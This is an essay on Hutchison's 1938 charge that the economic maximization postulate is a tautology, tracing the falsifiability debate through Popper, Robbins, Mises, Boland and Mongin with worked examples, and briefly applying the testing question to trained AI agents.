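# Hutchison's 1938 tautology charge and the falsifiability debate in economic methodology

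## What the maximization postulate says and what it means to test it

Economists usually explain behaviour by assuming that an agent chooses the option it ranks highest among those it has. This assumption, called the maximization postulate, is the starting point for the theory of consumer demand, in which a household chooses what to buy, and for the theory of the firm, in which a company ranks its plans by profit and chooses how much to produce. Since the 1930s economists and philosophers have argued over whether the postulate is a claim about how people behave, which could turn out to be false, or something closer to a definition, which no behaviour could violate and which would therefore carry no information about people. The English economist Terence Hutchison charged in a 1938 book that the postulate was empty, and much of the later debate is a reply to him.

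The suspicion that the postulate is a tautology is understandable. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, counts "Individuals choose what they most prefer" among the platitudes on which economists have built an elaborate mathematical theory. A platitude can be true and still have empirical content, but whether this one does depends on details that the short version leaves out.

### Rankings and utility functions

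A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent ranks higher. Suppose a shopper ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order counts. Jeremy Bentham, as Hausman recounts, thought of utility as a sensation that one might in principle measure, and in the 1870s William Stanley Jevons built an economic theory on that notion. Modern economists no longer treat utility as a sensation. When they write that tea has more utility than coffee for the shopper, they mean only that she prefers tea. Saying that somebody "has a utility function" therefore implies that the person's preferences are consistently ordered, but not that the person feels or computes any quantity.

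Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give the postulate an exact form. Take everything an agent might choose, the menus it might face, and the option it picks from each menu. The agent is a maximizer if a single ranking exists under which every pick is the best thing on its menu. The ranking has to cover every pair of options, and it has to be transitive: if tea ranks at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as juice, then tea ranks at least as high as juice. In terms of a utility function u, the option c(A) that the agent picks from a menu A must satisfy

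u(c(A)) ≥ u(x) for every option x on the menu A,

with the same u for all menus. A function that does this rationalizes the choices. The words "the same u" do nearly all the work. Anyone who may write down a new function for each menu can rationalize anything.

### Analytic statements, empirical statements and Popper's criterion

Hutchison's generation took its standards from the logical positivists, above all the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* entry, its members recognized only two classes of truths, analytic and empirical. Analytic statements, such as "Triangles have three angles," are true because of their form or the meanings of their words. They are tautologies, which state no facts and which no event could contradict, and the Circle counted all of logic and mathematics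 among them. Empirical statements, which the positivists also called synthetic, are about the world and have meaning only if experience can in some way test them. An economist who accepted this scheme had to show either which observations bear on the maximization postulate or which definitions make it true.

The Viennese philosopher Karl Popper drew the line differently in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book published in German in 1934. A statement belongs to empirical science if it is falsifiable, meaning that it excludes at least one event that somebody could conceivably observe. "It will rain here tomorrow" qualifies because a dry day would refute it, but nothing could refute "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow." Popper based the criterion on a logical asymmetry, since no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, while a single black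 one disproves it. He also concluded that a law has more content the more it prohibits. This is useful for economics because one can ask how much a postulate rules out, as well as whether it rules out anything.

Popper also said explicitly that his criterion separates science from non-science, not sense from nonsense. He thought that some untestable ideas, such as early speculation about atoms, had helped science advance. An economist could therefore concede to Popper that the maximization postulate is unfalsifiable without conceding that it is meaningless or useless, a distinction that a strict positivist would not have allowed.

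### Tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday

A shopper takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same shelf, which holds both. Whether she has broken the maximization postulate depends on what she is ranking.

Suppose it is a fixed ranking of drinks. Unless she ranks tea and coffee equally, Monday's choice requires u(tea) > u(coffee) and Tuesday's requires u(coffee) > u(tea). No function satisfies both, so she has broken the postulate. A shopper who ranks the drinks equally could take either on any day. Dasgupta and colleagues exclude this case by definition, since their agent picks exactly one option from each menu and picks the same one whenever the menu comes back. An experimenter could test for indifference by taking a penny off the tea on both days. An indifferent shopper who prefers to save money would then take tea both times, so if she still switches to coffee on Tuesday, indifference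 does not explain it.

Now suppose that she ranks pairs of a drink and a day of the week. There are four options instead of two: tea on Monday, coffee on Monday, tea on Tuesday and coffee on Tuesday. Monday's menu and Tuesday's menu have no option in common, so choices from them cannot conflict. A ranking that puts Monday tea above Monday coffee, and Tuesday coffee above Tuesday tea, rationalizes both choices. Dasgupta and colleagues use a similar case, a diner who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. The diner's preferences seem unstable to an observer who records only the dishes. Recording the weather too removes the inconsistency.

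Tea this Monday and coffee next Monday would still refute the ranking of drink-and-day pairs, but this ranking allows far more than a fixed ranking of drinks does. Two weeks of daily choices between two drinks can produce 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different records. Leaving ties aside, a fixed ranking of drinks allows two of them, all tea and all coffee. A ranking of drink-and-day pairs allows 2⁷, or 128, because the shopper can choose freely in the first week but must repeat those choices in the second.

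On a looser reading of the postulate, whatever the shopper picks counts as what she ranked highest. She ranked tea highest on Monday because she took it, and coffee highest on Tuesday for the same reason. All 16,384 records fit this reading, and so would her leaving with nothing. No choice she makes could refute the postulate, just as no weather could refute Popper's statement about rain or no rain.

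| What the ranking covers | Two-week records allowed, out of 16,384 | A record that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 2 | Tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday |
| Drink-and-day pairs | 128 | Tea one Monday, coffee the next |
| Whatever she picks, read off afterwards | 16,384 | None |

Some philosophers have defended a view close to this last version. Hausman explains that, on their view, "people do what they most prefer" is part of what we mean by action and preference, so explaining an action this way gives the agent's reasons and does not appeal to a law of nature. This position is coherent, but it means the postulate can no longer help predict what the shopper will buy on Wednesday.

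In practice, people slide from one version to another. An economist may start with a fixed ranking of drinks, find that Tuesday's choice contradicts it, and reply that coffee on a Tuesday is a different good. If the next Monday contradicts the ranking too, the economist can add the calendar date to the description, and then no two-week record is excluded. Yet redescribing the good is often correct. Dasgupta and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a party guest takes an apple from a tray that holds several, but takes an orange when only one apple is left. Most people would see nothing inconsistent in this, because taking the last apple is rude and so a different act from taking one of many. A redescription seems to be good, rather than empty, when it commits the economist to something new. For example, "She likes coffee on Tuesdays" predicts what she will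 choose next Tuesday, while "She liked coffee on that particular Tuesday" makes no prediction.

### Unfalsifiable without being a tautology

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that the maximization postulate is irrefutable but not true by definition. He stated it as "for every decision-maker there is something that he or she maximizes". Nobody can verify this, because nobody can check every decision-maker, or refute it, because nobody can search through everything that a given person might be maximizing. As Mongin (1986) remarked, the conclusion was not new, but Boland supplied a new argument for it from logical form.

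The argument fails as stated. Dasgupta and colleagues answer it with a deliberately silly claim of the same form: for every person brought up outside a clinic, there is some air pollutant, encountered in the first year of life, that makes people bald by twenty-five. One such person with a full head of hair at thirty refutes the claim, even though nobody could examine every pollutant. The phrase "there is something that..." protects a statement from refutation only if the something has no observable consequences, and a fixed ranking of drinks does have them. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the postulate, once stated exactly, is not a tautology, because logic does not guarantee that a person's choices will fit a single ranking.

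They nevertheless think that no outside observer can refute it, and their reason has to do with how tests work in general.

### What a failed prediction refutes

The postulate alone implies no prediction about the shopper. To predict that she will take tea again on Tuesday, we must also assume that both drinks are on the shelf, that she sees them, that the prices have not changed, and that she is not buying for a guest. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, describes such auxiliary assumptions as assumptions about the environment in which the test is supposed to take place, as distinct from the postulates that generate the hypothesis. If the postulate P and the auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a prediction, and the prediction fails, then at least one of P, A₁, ..., Aₙ is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

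Economists often fold many auxiliary assumptions into the ceteris paribus clause, the proviso that other things stay equal. The law of demand, for example, holds that people seek to buy more of a good when its price falls, but Hausman points out that they may not if their tastes change at the same time. When a shopper buys less tea after its price halves, an observer can check whether other things stayed equal if the clause lists them (income, the price of coffee, the weather). If the clause is open-ended, someone can always reply that something else must have changed.

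For Dasgupta and colleagues, the deepest auxiliary assumption is about how the observer describes the agent's options. When an agent appears inconsistent, either the observer has described the options as the agent sees them and the agent is inconsistent, or the description is wrong and the agent may or may not be consistent under the right one. The observer cannot tell which is true by watching the agent, and there are infinitely many possible descriptions. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the difficulty would disappear if the observer controlled every conceivable feature of the situation and knew it, but they consider this extremely unlikely in any actual experiment.

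Strategic settings add another complication, because an agent chooses moves but cares about outcomes. In one game that Dasgupta and colleagues construct, a player picks move a when a, b and c are available, and b when a, b and d are available. The player is rational even though this looks like the shopper's reversal, because changing the menu changes what the opponent will do, and so what each move leads to.

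Dasgupta and colleagues call this difficulty an instance of a general problem that affects the testing of any hypothesis, known as the Duhem-Quine thesis after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Physicists face it too and still test their theories. Popper granted that one can always save a theory by adding an assumption or changing a definition after the fact, and he answered with a rule of conduct that scientists should not do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry quotes his further demand that a tester specify beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. In the shopper's case, the tester would write down before Monday what counts as the same option. The postulate and the description together would then be falsifiable in the ordinary way. The logic is the same in economics as in physics, but I think testing is harder in economics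 because a physicist can usually check an instrument separately, while an economist has few ways of checking how a shopper sees a shelf.

### The debate from 1932 to 1991

The argument over these points spans six decades. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, set out the view that Hutchison would attack. In a passage that Hausman reprints, Robbins wrote that the main postulate of the theory of value is that individuals can order their preferences and in fact do so. He held that economists need no controlled experiments to establish this, because everyday experience makes it obvious. O'Brien (2009), in *Terence Wilmot Hutchison*, traces what followed. Hutchison published a short note on tautologies in 1934–5 and his book in 1938. The Chicago economist Frank Knight attacked the book in 1940, and Hutchison replied in 1941 from wartime Baghdad, without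 a printed copy of his own work. Mäki, in *Economics*, describes the book's position as logical positivism with elements of Popper mixed in.

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Fritz Machlup argued in 1955 that economists don't need to test a postulate as basic as maximization directly, only what follows from it when combined with other assumptions. During the 1970s and 1980s the discussion moved to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who began as a follower of Popper but assessed whole series of theories over time instead of single hypotheses. Boland's 1981 paper reopened the logical question. In 1991 Neil de Marchi and Mark Blaug published *Appraising Economic Theories*, a volume in which economists and philosophers assessed how well Lakatos's scheme had served economics.

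### Trained agents

The question now also arises for trained agents, which are AI systems that act and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Many current agents run on large language models. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain that developers first train a network to predict the next word in a text, then adjust it, for instance towards answers that human evaluators would score highly. The developers choose the training target, but they do not write the resulting goals into the system and cannot find them simply by inspecting it. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if such agents optimize, nobody can be sure what they are optimizing.

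Hadfield and Koh also cite five experimental papers that found language models behaving consistently with expected utility maximization, the version of the postulate for risky choices, in which an agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. They are wary of the result, partly because other work casts doubt on whether the models' preferences are stable. Researchers also have to solve the shopper's problem again before they can weigh such findings. If a model picks tea under one wording of a question and coffee under another, it has broken the postulate if its utility function is a fixed ranking of drinks, but not if the function ranks pairs of drink and wording. A researcher who redrew the utility function after every answer could make it fit any model.

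Nobody can put the shopper back in front of Monday's shelf, in Monday's mood and with no memory of having been there, but an experimenter with a fixed copy of a model can give it the same text again, or change one word and leave the rest alone. This comes much closer to the control that Dasgupta and colleagues thought out of reach, although it leaves open which features of the text the model treats as part of the option.

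## Hutchison's logical analysis of the economic postulates

Hutchison was twenty-two and just out of Cambridge when he wrote his first paper, a three-page note on tautologies in economic theory that appeared in 1934–5. He showed a draft to Robbins, his main target, and *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* describes the exchange as friendly and fruitful. He also heard Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle lecture at the London School of Economics, where Robbins taught. That led him to the Circle's journal and then to Popper's book, which no other English economist had yet read. He moved to Germany in 1935 and finished the manuscript of *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory* in 1937, while lecturing in Bonn. William Beveridge, who left the directorship of the School that year, was also impatient with theory. In his farewell address he complained of economists who "earn their living by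 taking in one another's definitions for mangling".

According to Almenar (2012), in *Terence W. Hutchison (1912-2007)*, Hutchison's 1938 book begins with the rule that a statement is scientific if people could conceivably test it, or other statements deduced from it, against experience, even if the test is not feasible today. Within science, Hutchison then distinguished statements with empirical content, which he called falsifiable, a word he took from Popper, from analytic statements, which have no empirical content, like those of mathematics. He did not object to analytic statements as such, but he complained that much of economic theory consisted of them and that economists worded it so loosely that it looked like information about the world.

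Hutchison's complaint contains three charges: that economists' deductions are tautologies, that the postulates they start from are tautologies, and that open-ended provisos protect their laws from refutation. His arguments establish the charge about deductions and much of the charge about provisos, but not the charge about postulates, which is the one people usually associate with him.

### The deductions

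Hutchison used "pure theory" to mean reasoning from assumptions to conclusions. For example, if a shopper ranks tea above coffee, always takes the drink she ranks highest, and finds only those two drinks on the shelf, then she takes tea. Nothing that happens in a shop could contradict this statement, because it covers only cases in which all three conditions hold. If she takes coffee, at least one of them did not hold. Hutchison concluded that the propositions of pure theory rule out no conceivable event. He thought economists therefore could not use them to forecast anything or to learn anything worthwhile about causes, because their conclusions were already contained in their definitions.

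He was right about this, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Newton's laws imply that a single planet circling a sun moves in an ellipse. No observation could therefore refute the sentence "if Newton's laws hold and nothing else disturbs the planet, its orbit is an ellipse," just as none could refute the sentence about tea. Yet nobody concludes that Newton's laws are empty. A valid deduction guarantees only that the prediction follows from the postulate and the circumstances, not that the postulate is true. The deduction lets us test the postulate, because the prediction can fail.

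The charge therefore counts only against people who offer the deduction itself as knowledge of the world. Some of Hutchison's contemporaries came close to doing so. Almenar names Friedrich von Wieser and other Austrian economists, who held that economic laws were exact, necessary and beyond refutation by observation because economists deduced them from certain postulates. Friedrich Hayek, who had studied in Vienna, accepted the point. He wrote in *Economics and Knowledge* that formal equilibrium analysis essentially consists of tautologies. He thought economists could turn them into claims about causes only by adding definite statements about how people acquire and communicate knowledge.

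### Perfect expectation

Hutchison used the name "Fundamental Assumption" for the rule of rational conduct from which economists reason, usually some rule of maximization. According to Almenar, he argued that all its historical versions share a premise about knowledge that economists had not admitted, namely that people's expectations are perfectly correct.

An example shows why the premise seems necessary. A baker has to decide overnight whether to bake 100 loaves or 150. Each loaf costs her £1 and sells for £2, and she throws away what she does not sell. She can sell 150 loaves on a dry day but only 100 on a wet one.

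| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Bakes 100 | £100 profit | £100 profit |
| Bakes 150 | £150 profit | £50 profit |

Suppose a baker bakes 150 loaves and rain reduces her sales. If maximizing means obtaining the largest profit available, she has failed, and only knowing the weather in advance could have guaranteed success. A theory in which everyone always maximizes must therefore assume that people know the future. Hutchison wrote that the assumption of perfect knowledge "assumes most or all economic problems out of existence", since most of what a business has to work out is what will happen.

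Relaxing the premise also caused problems. Almenar reports that Hutchison considered a model by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg in which two firms share a market. A firm may set its output expecting its rival to adapt. If both firms do this, at least one is wrong, and maximization alone no longer determines what each will produce. Hutchison concluded that once economists allow for uncertainty or competition among a few firms, they contradict the fundamental assumption and can no longer derive the equilibrium they wanted. He also concluded that the assumption is merely a definition, from which only tautologies can follow.

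That last step fails. "Everyone foresees the future correctly" is refuted by a single wet morning when the baker expected a dry one. With perfect expectation built in, the maximization postulate is false, and therefore not empty. To make it empty, an economist has to drop perfect expectation, assume instead that the baker did what she *expected* to be best, and infer her expectation from what she did. She baked 150, so the economist concludes that she thought a dry day likely, and would have concluded that she thought it unlikely had she baked 100. Neither batch size could then count against the postulate.

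But there can be other evidence of what a baker expected. Suppose she told her assistant the evening before that there was a 90 per cent chance of rain. Her expected profit from 150 loaves was then 0.9 × £50 + 0.1 × £150 = £60, against a certain £100 from the smaller batch. Anyone who believes what she told the assistant, and who assumes that she cares only about her average profit, has to conclude that she did not maximize. Hutchison's argument does prove that "people maximize" yields no predictions without an assumption about what they expect, and that economists had been using an assumption nobody believed.

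The problem remained after the book. *Terence Hutchison Special Issue* (2009), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, describes Hutchison's 1937 article on expectation as anticipating rational expectations and its difficulties. Rational expectations is the later assumption that people make the best forecasts their information allows and so make no systematic errors. Foldes (2016), in *Notes on revisiting "Methodological Prescriptions in Economics"*, still complains that economists use this assumption to fudge the question of how people actually form expectations, because they do not know the answer.

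### Open-ended provisos

A grocer sells 200 boxes of tea a week at £4. She cuts the price to £3 and still sells 200, which looks like a counterexample to the law of demand.

Hutchison's own example was a price rise after which sales do not fall, but his analysis applies equally to the grocer. He first asked whether the law, with its ceteris paribus clause, is a generalization that could be false or a statement about how economists use the words "price" and "amount demanded". He showed that economists rarely made this clear, and that what the grocer has found depends on the answer. The Old Canard's *The "Ceteris Paribus" Assumption* (2014) reprints his discussion at length.

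If the law of demand is a generalization, then without the ceteris paribus clause, a grocer's flat sales after a price change refute it. Hutchison thought that economists had added the clause because the law had failed too often without it, so they owed their readers an account of how far it protected the law from refutation. The grocer could check a list of the things that must stay equal, but economists seldom supplied one. Without a list, "other things equal" tends to mean only "usually", and Hutchison observed that on this reading one could equally say that, ceteris paribus, a rise in price *increases* demand. Defenders of either law could describe each failure as an exception.

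If the law is analytic, it describes two points on a demand curve that economists have drawn sloping downwards, which is a matter of geometry. The only way to learn whether other things stayed equal in the grocer's shop is then to see whether she sold more tea. Since she did not, the conclusion is that other things changed. Hutchison called this procedure circular. He thought the Austrian economist Carl Menger favoured this reading, and remarked that it requires a very elastic idea of what the other things are.

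His most telling example came from John Maynard Keynes, who had contrasted the proposition that a decreased readiness to spend will, ceteris paribus, increase investment with the proposition that it will, ceteris paribus, diminish employment. The first follows by subtraction if total spending is among the things held equal. If a country spends £80 million on consumption and £20 million on investment, and consumption drops to £70 million, investment must rise to £30 million. The second follows in the same way if employment in capital goods is among the things held equal. If 80,000 people make consumer goods and 20,000 make capital goods, and 10,000 of the first group lose their jobs, total employment must fall to 90,000. Read this way, neither proposition describes what happens when people actually spend less, so there is no reason to prefer one of them as the truth.

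Hutchison thought an outsider could tell whether a sentence was an empirical law or a definition by watching how scientists responded to an apparent counterexample, but not from the sentence's wording. He imagined chemists warming a substance that behaves like a gas in every other test but does not expand. They first suspect a mistake and repeat the experiment. If the substance still does not expand, they must either give up the law that all gases expand on warming or declare that the substance is not a gas. If they would choose the second option on every conceivable occasion, the law was a definition all along, true only because they would accept nothing as a counterexample.

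This is the strongest part of the book, but it also most clearly shows the limits of the charge about provisos. By Hutchison's own standard, whether the law of demand is empty depends on how economists respond to cases like the grocer's, and he offered telling examples of their responses but no systematic record. He did establish that an unspecified clause *permits* economists to save the law from any counterexample. His remedy was accordingly modest. Economists could keep the clause but should use it less often, and only with generalizations that hold in a large percentage of cases and have exceptions of a clearly describable type. He thought physicists could use it more freely because the "other things" in physics themselves follow known laws.

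The charge also concerns the laws, not the maximization postulate, and a law can fail while the postulate holds. Hutchison mentioned the well-known case of poor people who buy more bread when its price rises. Suppose a family with £18 a week needs ten portions of food, prefers meat at £3 a portion, and fills up on bread at £1. It buys four portions of meat and six of bread. When bread goes up to £1.50, the family can afford only two portions of meat if it is still to get ten portions in all, so it buys eight of bread. It has bought more bread at a higher price, though both times it chose the best it could afford by the same ranking. As Foldes notes, the modern theory of consumer choice does not in general imply that demand curves slope downwards, because a price change also makes people richer or poorer. Showing that economists protect the law of demand therefore does not show that the postulate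 is a tautology.

### Positivist, ultra-empiricist or Popperian

The seriousness of the charge depends on the philosophy behind it. A strict positivist would call an untestable postulate meaningless, but Popper would call it merely unscientific. Readers have never agreed on which view Hutchison held.

Knight's hostile review treated Hutchison as a logical positivist. In 1955 Machlup called him an ultra-empiricist, meaning someone who insists on testing each assumption separately. Kurt Klappholz and Joseph Agassi credited him in 1959 with introducing Popper's criterion to economics, and Mark Blaug repeated this in his 1980 survey of economic methodology. In a 1982 book, the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell said Hutchison had introduced positivism instead. Caldwell later explained that he had mainly meant the narrower point that Hutchison was the first economist to quote positivist philosophers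 in a major book on method.

Klappholz and Agassi both belonged to a 1950s seminar at the London School of Economics. Foldes, also a member, remembers its main programme as replacing Robbins's reliance on self-evident postulates with Popper's conjectures and refutations. Klappholz and Agassi themselves held that the only general rule of method economists need is to be critical. Hutchison had attacked Robbins with Popper's vocabulary twenty years earlier, which helps explain why they took him for a forerunner.

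Hart (2003), in *Terence Hutchison's 1938 essay*, rejected all of these labels. He argued that they distract from Hutchison's central concern, the inadequacy of the deductive method of classical economics, and that Hutchison belongs in the long line of British empiricists. Hart (2011), in *Terence Hutchison and the introduction of Popper's falsifiability criterion to economics*, added that Klappholz and Agassi had failed to support their claim. He also pointed out that all three positions are inconsistent, and that hardly anyone had noticed how odd it was to attribute them to one author.

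Hutchison's text partly supports each reading. The word "falsifiable" comes from Popper, and the passage about the gas is close to Popper's warning against saving a theory by redefining its terms. Kizilkaya (2003) traces Hutchison's division between analytic and synthetic statements, which he drew in a 1937 article, to Felix Kaufmann, a philosopher who took part in the Vienna Circle's discussions. Other evidence counts against the Popperian reading. Hutchison wanted generalizations "verified as true in a large percentage of cases", while Popper denied that anyone can verify a law. Hutchison also used the word "induction" freely, and in his reply to Knight he seems to have treated testing and verifying as the same thing. Machlup's label fits poorly too, because the rule at the start of the book accepts statements that can be tested only through their consequences. Hart seems to describe Hutchison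 best, as an empiricist who borrowed from several philosophers without following any of them consistently.

### Boland's "all-and-some" argument

Boland tried in 1981 to answer the charge that the postulates are tautologies without claiming that anyone can test them, and he restated the argument in *The principles of economics* (Boland, 1992). He argued that his sentence "For every decision-maker there is something that he or she maximizes" is not a tautology, because one can conceive of a person who maximizes nothing. It is an all-and-some statement, a type that the philosopher John Watkins had studied in the 1950s with examples such as "For every metal there is a melting point."

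Boland thought this form protected the postulate from critics such as Herbert Simon, who argued that people settle for options that are good enough, and Harvey Leibenstein, who argued that people often fail to maximize. If a critic produced someone who seemed to maximize nothing, a defender could always ask how the critic knew that this person maximized nothing. Boland allowed that the critics might be right but thought they could not prove it.

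Boland concluded that economists treat the postulate as metaphysics, meaning a statement they deliberately put beyond question to see how much they can explain with it. He insisted that he was not defending its truth. A statement is metaphysical in this sense because of how researchers use it, whereas a tautology is a tautology regardless of its use. In his example of the chemists, Hutchison held that a law they would never give up had become a tautology. Boland would call it metaphysical. His description is better unless the chemists have changed the meaning of "gas", because refusing to give up a claim does not make it true by definition.

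The weak point is the step from "all-and-some" to "irrefutable". The bald-by-twenty-five example of Dasgupta and colleagues shows that the step is invalid in general. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, had already shown that it fails for the maximization postulate itself. Mongin took Boland's "something" to be a utility function, so that the postulate becomes: for every consumer there exists a function V that represents his or her preferences. Suppose that a shopper strictly prefers tea to coffee, regards coffee as at least as good as juice, and regards juice as at least as good as tea. Then V must satisfy

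V(tea) > V(coffee) ≥ V(juice) ≥ V(tea),

which makes V(tea) greater than itself. No function can do that. Three choices are enough to reject infinitely many candidates at once, and nobody has to examine them one by one.

Mongin also discussed a simple formula, due to Simon, that helps to locate the mistake. Suppose that someone measures two quantities, x and y, several times, and finds y = 2 when x = 1 and y = 6 when x = 2. Compare two claims:

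- There is a number k such that, for every measurement, y = kx.
- For every measurement, there is a number k such that y = kx.

The measurements refute the first claim, since the first pair requires k = 2 and the second pair requires k = 3. They cannot refute the second claim, because it allows a new k each time. A statement is protected from refutation when its unknown can vary from one observation to the next, as when an economist rewrites the utility function after each choice. The phrase "there is" does not itself protect a statement, since both claims contain it.

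In a note to the 1992 version, Boland conceded, citing Mongin, that the trouble is that his sentence is incomplete. An economist who completes it, for instance by requiring the "something" to be transitive, may get a refutable statement. The sentence remains irrefutable if the "something" is left open, and here Hutchison has a better case than Boland allowed. If any function will do, everybody maximizes the one that assigns 1 to whatever they did on each occasion and 0 to everything else. One can prove this without observing anyone, as with any tautology. Boland can avoid this result by insisting that the "something" must be a goal the person really has. His sentence could then be false, as he wanted, but it would be a claim about what goes on in people's minds.

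### Caldwell's reply

Caldwell replied to Boland in 1983. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, he agreed that observed choices cannot refute the postulate, but attributed this to its vagueness and to the assumptions economists can make when it seems to fail.

Hutchison argued that the postulate that people maximize places no restriction on their choices because it does not specify whether they maximize money, reputation, leisure or something else. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the postulate restricts choices whatever people maximize. For example, a shopper who chooses coffee over tea, juice over coffee and tea over juice has no consistent ranking, whatever her goal.

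Caldwell's other argument is harder to dismiss. Economists have worked out consistency conditions, called revealed preference axioms, that a maximizer's choices must satisfy. Caldwell accepted that observers could catch people violating these conditions, but he denied that this would refute maximization, because an economist can always suppose that the person's tastes or information changed between choices. Dasgupta and colleagues respond that one can write the postulate so that any inconsistency violates it, whatever the cause. Their own definition uses a single ranking, so a change of taste counts as a failure to maximize.

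The response is logically correct, but few economists would accept the postulate it defends, since most would not give up maximization just because a shopper stopped liking tea. Once they allow for changes of taste, the postulate has its own ceteris paribus clause, "tastes and information staying the same". Hutchison's question about the law of demand then applies to the postulate too: how would anyone know whether the clause held? If the shopper switched to coffee the day after her dentist told her that tea was staining her teeth, an observer can check that the conversation took place and can predict that she will avoid red wine too. But if the only sign that her taste changed is that she bought coffee, the explanation would have fitted any purchase she made.

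## Introspection as evidence in Robbins, Mises and Knight

Several of Hutchison's opponents concluded that introspection gives economists a kind of evidence that physicists lack, and that the basic postulates of economics therefore need no outside test. Economists make choices too, so they know from experience what it is like to rank one thing above another. Similarly, a shopper usually knows whether her taste for tea has changed, even when an observer couldn't tell. Hutchison's opponents disagreed about what this evidence is. Robbins thought the postulates were simple facts of everyday experience. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises thought they were necessary truths of thought. Knight thought they belonged to a separate kind of knowledge, about human conduct, that comes from neither the senses nor logic.

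### Robbins and everyday experience

Robbins argued that neither history nor experiment could establish the theory of value. In history, two things may often happen together without one causing the other. Governments had in effect experimented by fixing prices, which produced queues and evasion, but a few such episodes could not support a general theory. Yet economists believed the theory as firmly as if they had many controlled experiments behind it. Robbins traced their confidence to an "elementary fact of experience", that we can judge whether one possible experience matters more to us than another. He derived demand, exchange and prices from this fact, with added assumptions about how many people are trading, what they know and what the law allows. He thought economists had to check these assumptions in each case, but did not need to check that people can make such judgments.

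Robbins thought there was less reason to doubt the existence of preferences than that of electrons, because physicists infer electrons from their effects, while each of us is directly acquainted with preferring one thing to another.

Robbins also argued against economists who wanted to drop mental terms altogether and work only with prices and quantities. What people will pay for something today depends partly on what they expect it to cost later, and nobody can see an expectation, so an economist who explains prices has to refer to what people think. This is a good argument that economics is partly about beliefs and preferences, but Robbins also needed to show that claims about them can't be tested, and the argument doesn't show that. When a baker tells her assistant to expect rain, for example, anyone in the shop can hear evidence of what she expects.

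Robbins was more cautious about certainty than his critics sometimes suggest. He imagined a researcher, Blank, who studied the herring market in 1907–8 and found an elasticity of demand of 1.3, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raised sales by about 1.3 per cent. Robbins saw no reason to expect that figure to last, since the demand for herrings depends on fashion, religion, cookery and the supply of other foods. He then considered the objection that the ranking postulate is also only probable, because people might conceivably value all their ends equally, and the theory would then predict nothing about what they do. Robbins granted this, but wrote that the difference between the postulate and Blank's figure, though one of degree, was so great that economists could treat it as one of kind.

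This concession protects him from the charge of tautology, because his postulate excludes something that could conceivably happen. It also weakens his case against testing, because evidence could in principle make a merely very probable postulate less probable.

The fact Robbins considered obvious is also weaker than the maximization postulate, which requires a single transitive ranking behind all of a person's choices. In the second edition of the *Essay* (1935), he treated complete consistency as a simplifying assumption, like perfect foresight. He pointed out that people may have better things to do than make all their comparisons agree, and that fully consistent conduct may be only a tiny part of what they do. A shopper knows from everyday experience that she preferred tea to coffee this morning, but that experience does not show her that this preference fits with every other choice she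 has made, and Robbins did not say that it does.

### Mises and the action axiom

Mises claimed more than high probability for economic theory. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962), he called a proposition a priori if the human mind cannot think its negation and all our thinking about the subject already implies it. He started from the action axiom, which holds that people act, meaning that they have ends and use means to try to reach them. Scheall (2016), in *What is Extreme about Mises' Extreme Apriorism?*, collects the passages in which Mises argued that we grasp this "from within", as we grasp logic and mathematics, and that no amount of experience could teach it to a being that did not already know what action is. Mises held that whatever follows logically from the axiom is perfectly certain and also true of real events.

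The axiom is hard to deny, because someone who argues that people never act is using an argument as a means to the end of persuading a listener. But this proves only that somebody sometimes acts.

Mises left some questions to observation. In *Epistemological Problems of Economics* (1933), he wrote that only experience can show whether people trade by barter or with money. The theorems about money hold wherever people use it, and they would still have been meaningful if nobody ever had. Scheall uses this point to separate two questions that Mises's defenders have often confused: how much of economics he exempted from testing, and why. On the first, Mises looks moderate, because the only premise he explicitly called a priori was the action axiom. On the second, his reasons were more extreme than those of other economists who reasoned from self-evident premises. Robbins, for example, had written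 that we know of scarcity from both introspection and observation.

Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, joined the dispute in 1957 with *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"*. Hutchison and Machlup were then arguing over whether economists must check their assumptions or only the predictions drawn from them. Rothbard thought Hutchison had the better position. He argued that physicists can isolate and test the consequences of a theory but have no direct knowledge of ultimate causes, so it makes sense for them to judge assumptions by results. He thought economists were in the opposite position, because they know directly that people act but cannot test theories against a historical record that mixes too many causes. They should therefore make sure that their assumptions are true, though he believed that reflection had already settled this and that they did not need to collect statistics.

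Mises took the action axiom to be a law of thought, while Rothbard, who followed Aristotle and Aquinas, took it to be a law of reality that we know through inner experience. Rothbard therefore accepted that it could be called empirical, though he thought nobody could conceive of its being false.

Hutchison had objected that "everyone maximizes utility" is a disguised definition, which means only that people maximize what they maximize. Rothbard replied that it follows from the action axiom and is therefore a truth about the world. One of his examples shows why this reply fails. A businessman accepts a lower money profit to give a good job to a ne'er-do-well nephew. On Rothbard's account, he has still maximized his "psychic profit", which includes the satisfaction of seeing his nephew provided for. If the businessman had turned the nephew away, Rothbard would have had to say that he maximized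 his psychic profit then too.

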